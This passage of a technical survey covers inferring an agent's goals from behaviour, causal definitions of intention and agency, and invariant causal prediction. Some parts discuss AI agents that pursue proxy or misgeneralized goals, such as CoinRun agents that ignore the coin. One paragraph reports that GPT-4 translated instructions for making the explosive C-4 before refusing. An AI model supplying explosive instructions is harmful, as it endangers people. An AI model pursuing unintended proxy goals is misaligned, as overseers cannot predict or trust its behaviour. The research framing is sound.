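Invisible changes to a reward are harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For most of these data sources, that is true when the reward is used to compute the best policy for the same environment, but the results can differ greatly when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to square A or square B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either square has the same average as 12 for A and −10 for B, so a noisy agent's behaviour fits both. If the action always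 leads to B in the new environment, it earns 1 under the first reward and −10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned this way can have any average value for actions whose effects have changed.

This seems to contradict the theorem that a second environment is usually enough, but the two cases differ in what earns the reward. Cao and colleagues attach the reward to a state and an action, so the agent on the slippery floor received its 9 points for trying to enter the square. If it had received them only for getting in, and incurred the charges only for leaving or staying, the points and charges would cancel on any floor, though a change in the discount rate could still expose them. Before using a second environment, an observer must therefore decide whether the agent's reward could depend on outcomes, as it plausibly does for a goal such as touching a coin.

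### When the agent may be making mistakes

The theorems also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer knows the full policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

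Any reward can be part of such a pair, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return π. Several pairs fit every agent:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

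If a sensible pair (p, R) of planner and reward fits the behaviour, so does an agent with reward −R that is as bad at pursuing −R as the first agent is good at pursuing R. The agent with w = 0.62 might therefore be skilfully seeking coins and level ends, or trying to avoid both and always failing. It might also care only about coins but fail to plan for those more than 4 steps farther away than the end. Testing in more environments may not help, because the planner can be wrong in those too.

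Choosing the simplest pair would tend to favour the three above over a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the three above contain little else, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account must also specify where and how far the person's choices fall short of their goals. For example, people will offer more or less for a product after seeing an irrelevant number, and the size of this effect varies between products. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a pair from its negative, since their programs differ by only two minus signs.

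The proof that any reward fits takes two lines, but the claim that realistic accounts of people are much more complex than the three pairs is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence such as disagreements about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language. The right pair would have the shortest program in a suitably contrived language, but designing that language would require already knowing the right pair.

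Another reply is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. One method they consider promising starts from a model of a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. They are less hopeful about treating every bias as the best use of limited thinking time. They argue that this would be extremely hard to carry out and would assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

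Rolland and colleagues can relax their assumptions a little, because their theorems still hold if another function from a broad class replaces entropy in the model of the agent's randomness. The observer still has to know which function it is, and Rolland and colleagues leave open whether this flexibility captures real behaviour any better.

The CoinRun experimenters in section 3 also relied on a normative assumption. They didn't consider that an agent running past the coin might be seeking it with a planner that was excellent at everything except coins. Such selective incompetence would be strange, which is a good reason to set that explanation aside, but this reason comes from a view about what agents are like, not from the recorded moves.

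### Predicting behaviour in an unseen environment

An observer may care less about an agent's goal than about what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's past behaviour implies about its behaviour in new situations. They make three favourable assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. The agent chooses whatever is best according to its world model, which is its internal account of causes and effects. This model correctly predicts the results of every choice in the training environment.

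Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Of every 100 patients in training, 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment A makes 20 of these 40 healthy, and treatment B makes all 40 healthy. Over all 100 patients, 40 are healthy after treatment A and 60 after treatment B. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other 60 patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. With the second drug, treatment A might therefore make anywhere from 20 to 80 patients healthy, and treatment B anywhere from 40 to 100. So B could make anywhere from 40 fewer to 80 more patients healthy than A. A world model that matches the training data perfectly could predict any difference in this range, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

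The uncertainty shrinks if the new situation was common in training. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients had good blood pressure and responded at the same rates. Treatment A would then make between 40 and 60 patients healthy, and treatment B between 80 and 100, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions of this kind for shifts that set a variable to a known value, and show that experience in several environments can tighten the bounds. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out either choice.

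The bounds also widen if the agent pursues a proxy goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of the patients who really become healthy. The lower bound on the advantage of B then falls from −40 to −64 patients. If the measure has no known relation to real health, the bound falls to −100, and the observer can predict nothing.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the agent's world model (its understanding of its environment) as known and infers the goal, while Bellot and colleagues take the goal as known and ask about the world model. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that when both are unknown, behaviour can't identify them without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour. An agent that refuses to go 5 extra steps for a coin may value the end of the level at more than a third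 of the total, or it may value only the coin but have a world model in which a pit blocks the way.

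## How do causal models of agents define a goal through interventions?

Past behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model. But when an agent learns that its actions now have different effects, how it changes its policy depends on its goal. Several researchers have therefore defined goals in terms of such changes. Under these newer definitions, an experimenter changes how actions lead to outcomes and checks whether the agent adopts a new policy, rather than disturbing a variable and checking whether the agent resists, as in the Test for the Controlled Variable (section 2).

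### Agents as systems that would adapt

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes are chance variables (facts about the world), decisions (what an agent chooses) and utilities (what the agent tries to maximize). On an ordinary CoinRun level, the agent's choice determines whether it reaches the end wall, and reaching the wall determines whether it touches the coin. The arrows are the same whether the agent seeks the coin or the wall, but the utility is touching the coin in the first case and reaching the wall in the second. People who draw such diagrams often assume which variable is the utility.

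*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and proposes experiments to identify them. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method from section 3 could misclassify such a rock as an agent, because it uses only the system's actual behaviour.

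Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Changing q to 0.1 or p to 0.25 swaps these chances, and a mouse that knows of the change will choose left.

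Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every variable a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that produces the variable's value. In this example, the mechanism nodes are p, q and the mouse's policy. Moving the mouse to the left-hand square on one occasion changes an ordinary variable, while making the floor more slippery for many trials changes a mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change and adapt.

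### Separating ends from means

The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and in where the cheese is. The experimenter can test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

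1. For every pair of variables, including mechanism nodes, hold everything else fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, stop W from affecting anything further along. If V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's, then W matters for its own sake.
3. Stop V from affecting anything. If V's mechanism no longer responds, V had been responding because of what it could bring about.
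4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

Suppose that a CoinRun agent learns about every change before it chooses its course. The procedure then gives these results:

| Change | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that seeks the end |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin away from the wall | Changes course | Keeps its course |
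| Move the wall, with the coin still beside it | Changes course | Changes course |
| Award the coin at random, then move the wall | Keeps its course | Changes course |

Moving the coin is enough to tell these two agents apart. Awarding it at random also shows that the coin-seeker wanted to reach the wall only as a means of getting the coin, while for the end-seeker the coin is a side effect. An agent that wanted both would change course in all three cases.

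Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that the agent chooses optimally after every intervention and that it breaks ties in a fixed way. The tie-breaking assumption matters when the experimenter awards the coin at random, because every course is then equally good for the coin-seeker. If it switched course for no reason when the wall moved, an observer would wrongly conclude that it cared about the wall.

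### Making an outcome certain

*The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a simpler intervention. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other choice would make that choice at least as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. The destruction of Alice's car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

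For a policy π, an alternative π′ and a set of outcomes Y, the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

Suppose that a CoinRun agent loses 1 point for the effort of running to the end and loses nothing by staying at the start. An agent that values only the coin, at 10 points, earns 9 by running. If it were certain to get the coin either way, it would earn 10 by staying, so it intended to get the coin. An agent that values only reaching the end, also at 10 points, earns 9 by running. It would earn nothing by staying even if it were certain to get the coin, so for this agent the coin is a side effect.

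If a conveyor belt carries the character to the wall whatever it does, both agents would earn 10 points by staying put, because the coin is at the wall. Both therefore intended to reach the end, one for its own sake and the other as a means to the coin. Guaranteeing that they reach the end doesn't separate the agents, because it also guarantees the coin. Guaranteeing only the coin would separate them, because the coin-seeker would stop going to the wall while the end-seeker would still go.

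An agent may also need several reasons to act. Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single reason would be enough. The full definition uses a smallest set of outcomes that would together satisfy the condition. This works for Alice but can miss a target when one outcome causes another. Suppose the coin and the end are worth 5 points each and running deducts 1, so running earns 9. If only the coin is guaranteed, staying earns 5. If the end is guaranteed, the agent gets the coin too, and staying earns 10. The end alone satisfies the condition, so the coin does not count as intended under the definition, although it supplies half the value. To detect the agent's interest in the coin, an experimenter would first have to move the coin away from the wall.

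These calculations require knowing what the agent values. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

This test is the basis for the paper's conclusion (section 3) that the original CoinRun agent never intended to get the coin. But the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because nobody checked every combination of outcomes. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course when the coin was directly in front of it.

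The paper also tests the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana" once, and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once the user had done so, so the user saying "monkey" was an intended means.

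In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain, the definition implies that it had intended to give the user that knowledge. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. It also suggests that the mention of C-4 may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. Either way, the added sentence did more than make an outcome certain, so the change in behaviour is poor evidence of what GPT-4 had been trying to do.

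*The Reasons that Agents Act* acknowledges that its behavioural definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts. Applied as loosely as in the CoinRun example, the definition might even cover a thermostat, since a thermostat leaves the furnace off when something else is sure to keep the sensor at 20 °C. According to the paper, the definition is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as maximizing some utility.

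Arghal and colleagues later ran, in effect, a test for means with GPT-OSS-20B, the grid-walking model from section 1. The model always collected the key when a locked door blocked the way but rarely did so without the door, so the key was mostly a means. It may not have been only that, because when two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

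### How well a target predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness measures how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes a utility U than by guessing at random. For a single decision between n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n),

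where π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The parameter β represents how reliably the agent chooses better actions, and the score uses whichever value fits best. Random behaviour scores 0. A mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or right scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time.

An invented game shows what happens with coextensive targets. A character starts in the middle of a corridor, and the end of the level is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent goes towards the end 90% of the time, wherever the coin is, which gives a score for the end of

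0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + log 2 = 0.37.

| Position of the coin | Score for the end | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| On either side at random | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always on the side away from the end | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The coin and the end get equal scores as long as the coin is always at the end. Placing the coin at random separates the scores, because the agent then reaches the coin only half the time. Always placing it on the opposite side makes the scores equal again, because "avoid the coin" then predicts the same moves as "go to the end". MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure treats minimizing a utility as just as goal-directed as maximizing it. Making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance would distinguish the two, and the coin's score when it is always on the opposite side would become −0.37.

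The measure cannot generally separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, and those variables carry all the information linking the actions to the target, the intermediate variables score at least as high as the target. So if an agent appears to be pursuing something next week, it must appear to be pursuing something tomorrow at least as strongly. On ordinary CoinRun levels, reaching the wall would always score at least as high as touching the coin, even for an agent that cared only about coins.

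A narrower target can also score higher than the one the agent was built to optimize. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region in a windy grid and calculated the best policy for each size. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When they searched for the utility that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

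*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proposes measuring whether an agent could have influenced the outcome. Its measure of agency is the probability of the outcome if the agent does its best to achieve it, minus the probability if the agent does its best to avoid it. If a coin fell on the character whatever it did, the difference would be zero, and touching the coin would not be evidence that the character was seeking it. A separate "intention quotient" is strong evidence of intentional behaviour when it is close to 1. When the recorded behaviour is too little for a confident assessment, the method generates further runs under altered circumstances.

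### Whether the agent can respond

All the tests that use interventions depend on the agent being able to respond to the change. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition, even though it passes the test in section 2. Levine notes that a thermostat wired to an air conditioner responds to each drop in temperature with more cooling. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, they count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

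This choice changes the answer for CoinRun. If experimenters move the coin and retrain the agent, it learns to collect the coin, so the training process counts as an agent that pursues the coin, but the fixed policy keeps running right. Retraining shows only what the training process rewards, which the experimenters already knew. To learn which target the trained agent acquired, they have to change something it can detect without retraining, such as the coin's position on the screen.

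MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. A model of the same mouse can treat the position of the cheese either as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the first case. MacDermott and colleagues' own score avoids this problem, but it describes behaviour only in the situations that produced the data. They suggest that computing it under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

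Near-optimal behaviour is an even stronger assumption. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent with a known utility that learns of each intervention in advance. If its policy is always close to the best one, its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of the relevant part of its environment. Anyone who assumes near-optimal adaptation is therefore also assuming that the agent's behaviour reflects accurate knowledge of causes and effects. (The bounds by Bellot and colleagues in section 5 required this accuracy only in training.)

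Agents may also fail to use the abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this in eight models available in early 2025. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result).

A model scores 0.5 if it could build a 19 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one, when random choices would give 15 cm. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring a block. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and they often took too few measurements to find out which blocks were tallest. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. If such a model fails to change course after an intervention, it may still have the outcome as a goal but not be using its full abilities to pursue it.

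### Which variables the observer includes

The result also depends on which variables are in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues note that if the true utility is missing, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities. An observer who left out the coin would therefore conclude that a coin-seeker's goal was to reach the wall. MacDermott and colleagues show that any agent whose moves are fully predictable gets the highest possible score for optimizing its own moves if the observer allows a flexible enough utility, so a high score for that variable is not evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve.

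The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. For a simple system with an actor and a critic, like the CoinRun agents in section 3, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction of reward, and the critic maximizes the accuracy of that prediction. If the model leaves out the critic and its prediction, there is one agent, which maximizes reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains why, using a formal account of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one.

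Jørgensen and colleagues also address the constant utility from section 1, under which every variable counts as an agent. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but does not determine which utility a non-trivial agent has.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a problem that better experiments would only partly solve. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each added detail creates another candidate goal that needs its own test. The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious objection to treating the measure as an objective property of the agent, but it matters less when an observer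 is comparing two specific goals, such as the coin and the end, and can arrange a case that separates them.

Because agents adapt, they also create a difficulty for other causal methods. Many of these methods assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in different countries. The mouse violates this assumption, because its policy changes when the ice does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on this assumption are suitable only where no agent helps produce the data, and they hope their procedure can detect where the assumption fails.

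## How does invariance across environments identify the causes of a variable?

Altitude, the example in section 6, predicts temperature in the same way everywhere, but the number of ski lifts near a weather station does not. A rule based on lifts might work in Switzerland but would fail in Nepal, which has higher mountains and few lifts. Statisticians use such differences between environments to find the causes of a variable. Their methods are best suited to physical and biological systems in which no agent adapts to the changes.

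In this literature, "target" means the variable whose causes a researcher wants to find, not something a system pursues. It is usually written Y.

### Why causes predict reliably

Suppose that someone disturbs any of the variables in a system except Y. As Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes then stays the same. In every environment,

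Y = g(X_S*, ε),

where S* is the set of direct causes, g is the function that links them to Y, and ε is noise. The causes can have a different distribution in each environment, but g and the distribution of ε must not change, and ε must be independent of the causes.

Invariance holds only for the complete set of direct causes. At the same altitude, a station in Nepal is usually warmer than one in Switzerland, because latitude also affects temperature. If latitude is left out, the relationship between altitude and temperature differs between the two countries.

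*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) traces the idea of invariance to economists of the 1940s, who called it autonomy. Peters and colleagues' later contribution was to use it in reverse, by searching for sets of predictors with a stable relationship to Y and inferring causes from them. The inference needs care because such a set may not be the set of causes.

### Testing every set of predictors

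Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues proposed, has three steps:

1. Group the data by environment and list the variables that might be causes of Y.
2. For every subset of these variables, including the empty set, test whether Y depends on the subset in the same way in all environments. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at significance level α.
3. Report the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

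With probability at least 1 − α, everything in the output is a true direct cause:

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

S* is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts S*, step 3 includes it in the intersection, so the output can't contain anything outside S*. Mistakes about other subsets may change which true causes appear in the output, but they can't add a false one. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, even if there are thousands.

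The method assumes that no environment alters Y's own mechanism and that no unmeasured variable affects both Y and its causes. The researcher doesn't have to know which of the other variables the environments disturbed, or how.

### A worked example

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise.

Both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so the variance of Y is 2 and then 5, and that of X₂ is 3 and then 6. The slope from regressing Y on X₂ is their covariance divided by the variance of X₂, which gives 2/3 and 5/6. With unlimited data, the tests would give these results:

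| Predictors | When X₁ has variance 1 | When X₁ has variance 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Accepted |
| X₂ | Slope 2/3, error variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, error variance 5/6 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Accepted |

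The accepted sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. Only X₁ belongs to both, so the method reports X₁.

In both environments, X₂ alone predicts Y with a smaller error than X₁ does, so an analyst looking for the best single predictor would choose an effect of Y over its cause. The mistake is detectable because the slope for X₂ changes between environments. When Y varies more, a larger share of the variation in X₂ comes from Y rather than from noise, so X₂ becomes a better guide to Y.

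The set {X₁, X₂} passes because neither environment disturbed the way Y produces X₂. If the noise in X₂ had variance 3 in the second environment, the slopes on X₁ and X₂ there would be 3/4 and 1/4, and {X₁} would be the only accepted set.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) states the general pattern. If the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. "Varied enough" means that predictions shift for every set that lacks a direct cause and for every set that contains an effect. The example meets only the first condition. That is enough to make the intersection of the invariant sets equal S*, because S* is always invariant and, under that condition, every other invariant set contains it.

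With real data, the test has to detect the difference between slopes of 2/3 and 5/6 for X₂. Peters and colleagues offer a fast version of the test, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) observe in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* that tests on errors can miss a change in slopes. In the example, with equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled slope for X₂ is 7/9, which leaves error variances of about 0.70 and 0.85. Comparing slopes would take roughly 100 observations per environment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, while comparing these variances would take more than 800.

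### When the method returns nothing

Now suppose that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ in both environments, rather than an effect of Y. The sets {X₁} and {X₂} both pass, but they share no member, so the output is empty and the method identifies no cause. More data from the same environments would not distinguish X₁ from X₂, just as more runs on ordinary CoinRun levels would not separate the coin from the wall. A third environment in which X₂ differed from X₁ would distinguish them, because Y would follow X₁ there.

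The output is also empty whenever Y has the same distribution in all environments, because the empty set then passes. This always happens with a single environment, and Peters and colleagues show that it can happen even when an experimenter has intervened on every cause. For example, Y could be A + B + noise, where B is −A plus a noise term with the same distribution as A. Without intervention, the two As cancel, leaving B's noise plus Y's own. Fixing A at zero leaves the same sum. Fixing B at zero leaves A plus Y's noise, which has the same distribution as that sum. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, and the method finds no causes.

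Such exact cancellation should be rare. Patel describes a more ordinary way for a cause to stay hidden. If one cause pushes Y close to its maximum, changes in the other causes hardly affect Y.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can recover every direct cause of Y if the experimenter disturbs each variable other than Y in a separate environment. A single environment that changes the noise in all these variables at once, by random amounts, is also enough. Disturbing only one variable can sometimes be enough, if it is a direct cause of Y that all the other direct causes influence and that influences none of them. Disturbing an effect of Y only helps to rule out that effect as a cause.

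In simulations by Peters and colleagues, their method's caution limited how often it found the exact set of causes. They generated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 random linear models. With α set to 0.05, their method kept its rate of false claims at or below about 5%, while every rival method reached 40% or more in some models. But it was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 models. LiNGAM, which exploits noise that isn't normally distributed, was best in 54.

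### If the mechanism of Y changes

When an environment alters Y's own mechanism, S* is no longer invariant and the guarantee no longer holds. The result is often harmless. In the worked example, if the noise in Y had variance 4 in the second environment, the method would reject all four sets and identify no causes.

The method can also give a wrong answer. Suppose X₂ is a meter that reads Y without error. Y then equals X₂ in every environment, so {X₂} passes. If the noise in Y changes across environments, {X₁} fails, and the method reports the meter's reading as a cause of Y. Peters and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that exclude perfect copies like this one, a false set can pass only if another set containing only direct or indirect causes of Y also passes. The method then reports only causes, though some may be indirect.

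They also suggest that researchers who suspect a few environments affected Y directly could count a set as invariant if its predictions agree in all but a stated number of environments. This protects the true causes from rejection but also makes false sets harder to reject.

### Deleting genes in yeast

Peters and colleagues ran their main test on real data using an existing yeast dataset. It contains the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as the other.

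The deletions also provided a way to check the answers. To test whether gene A affects gene B, Peters and colleagues withheld the strain without gene A, along with about a third of the other strains. They also left out any strain without gene B, because that deletion would have changed B's own mechanism. When the method identified A as a cause of B, they counted the answer as correct if B's activity in the strain without A fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of random guesses would pass this test.

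Peters and colleagues could not test every subset of 6,169 other genes, so they used a standard prediction algorithm to pick ten candidates for each gene. They then tested subsets of up to three candidates, 176 per gene, and kept only results with a single identified cause.

Of the pairs the method produced, eight could be checked, and six of those were correct. If the pairs are independent, guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Two of the eight highest-ranked pairs from each of two other causal methods were correct, and ranking pairs by correlation gave one or two. The success rate depended on the settings. A different algorithm for picking candidates gave five correct pairs out of eight, and allowing a looser model fit gave 9 out of 21 or 8 out of 17.

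These results are strong evidence that invariance can find real effects, but weaker evidence for the guarantee. Peters and colleagues had set the error rate so that the probability of even one false claim across all the genes should have been about 1%, yet two of the eight claims failed. Unmeasured variables or nonlinear effects may have broken the assumptions, or the check's own 1% criterion may have missed a real effect. The check also couldn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, since deleting either kind can change gene B. Eight claims are also few for a dataset this large.

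Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American school pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away. Y was whether the pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. Such a split is legitimate if the splitting variable isn't an effect of Y, and distance from a college comes before the degree. Of 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. At the 90% confidence level, the method identified two influences. Higher test scores made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. Peters and colleagues assumed that distance has no direct effect on earning a degree, which is debatable because living near a college can make attending it cheaper. No experiment was available to check the result.

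### Nonlinear effects, time series and hidden variables

The principle also applies to nonlinear models, where a set S of variables is invariant if, once their values are known, knowing the environment gives no further information about Y. This is hard to test. According to Patel, no test of this kind is reliable for all distributions without further assumptions. Two natural designs that Patel tried rejected truly invariant sets in 49.3% and 100% of cases, when the rate should have been 5%. These false rejections undermine the guarantee, which depends entirely on accepting S*. Patel's preferred design came closer to 5% but still rejected too often. The environments must also overlap, because if a disturbance moves a predictor to values that never occur in other environments, there is nothing to compare.

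Zhang and colleagues mention other extensions for predicting categories, counts and censored outcomes, such as survival times that a study ended too early to observe. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) applies the invariance principle to quantiles of Y, such as the median, instead of its average.

In a time series, successive periods can serve as environments, and earlier values of each variable can be added as predictors. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters published a version of the method for such data in 2019. The assumption that Y's own mechanism stays the same is harder to meet in a time series, because a mechanism that drifts over the years would make even the true causes look unstable.

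Hidden variables require a different test. Suppose that an unmeasured variable H, with variance 1, affects both X₁ and Y:

X₁ = H + Z and Y = X₁ + H + noise.

Let Z have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives slopes of 1.5 and 1.2, because X₁ is correlated with H, and less strongly when Z varies more. The slopes differ, so the standard test would reject X₁, the true cause.

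Alternatively, Peters and colleagues look for a coefficient c that gives Y − cX₁ the same distribution in both environments, without requiring this difference to be independent of X₁. With c = 1, the difference is H + noise, whose distribution doesn't change between environments. Any other value of c leaves some of Z in the difference, and Z's distribution does change. The method finds both the cause and the size of its effect, provided the environments don't affect H and affect Y only through the measured predictors. It also takes much more computation, because ordinary regression can't find c. A brute-force search has to try many combinations of coefficients, and their number grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

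### Choosing the largest invariant set

Intersecting the accepted sets often leaves little or nothing. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, instead look for the invariant set that predicts Y best. Their estimator chooses coefficients β to minimize

Σ_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + κ Σ_j Σ_e (E_e[(Y − β·X)X_j])²,

where e runs over the environments and j over the predictors with non-zero coefficients. The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand term penalizes any selected predictor that still correlates with the errors in some environment. If the weight κ is large enough, only sets with no such correlation remain in contention, and the most accurate of them wins.

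In the worked example, the estimator selects both X₁, the cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y, with slopes of 1/2. Both variables are uncorrelated with the errors in both environments, and using them together halves the error variance left by X₁ alone. If the noise in X₂ also changed between the environments, the penalty would remove X₂.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) show in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* that, in the general case, such a search selects the direct causes of Y, any direct effects of Y that the disturbances have not reached, and the other direct causes of those effects. They call these variables "pragmatic direct causes". Predictions based on them stay correct as long as future disturbances affect only the variables that past ones did. To select only the direct causes, a researcher generally has to disturb every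 direct effect of Y that isn't downstream of another direct effect.

They also built a nonlinear version from neural networks. One network predicts Y from a selection of variables. For each environment, a separate network uses the same variables to search for patterns in the predictor's errors, and training penalizes the predictor for every pattern found.

Gu and colleagues tested this version on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal relationships are known from physics. Y was the infrared reading of a sensor behind two polarizing filters. Its direct causes were the intensities of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The other candidates were five other sensor readings and an electric current. The data came from two environments, one undisturbed and one in which those five sensor readings were slightly altered. With 1,000 observations from each, the neural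 version recovered the five direct causes. A linear version missed the angles, because the amount of light that passes through the filters depends on the squared cosine of the difference between them.

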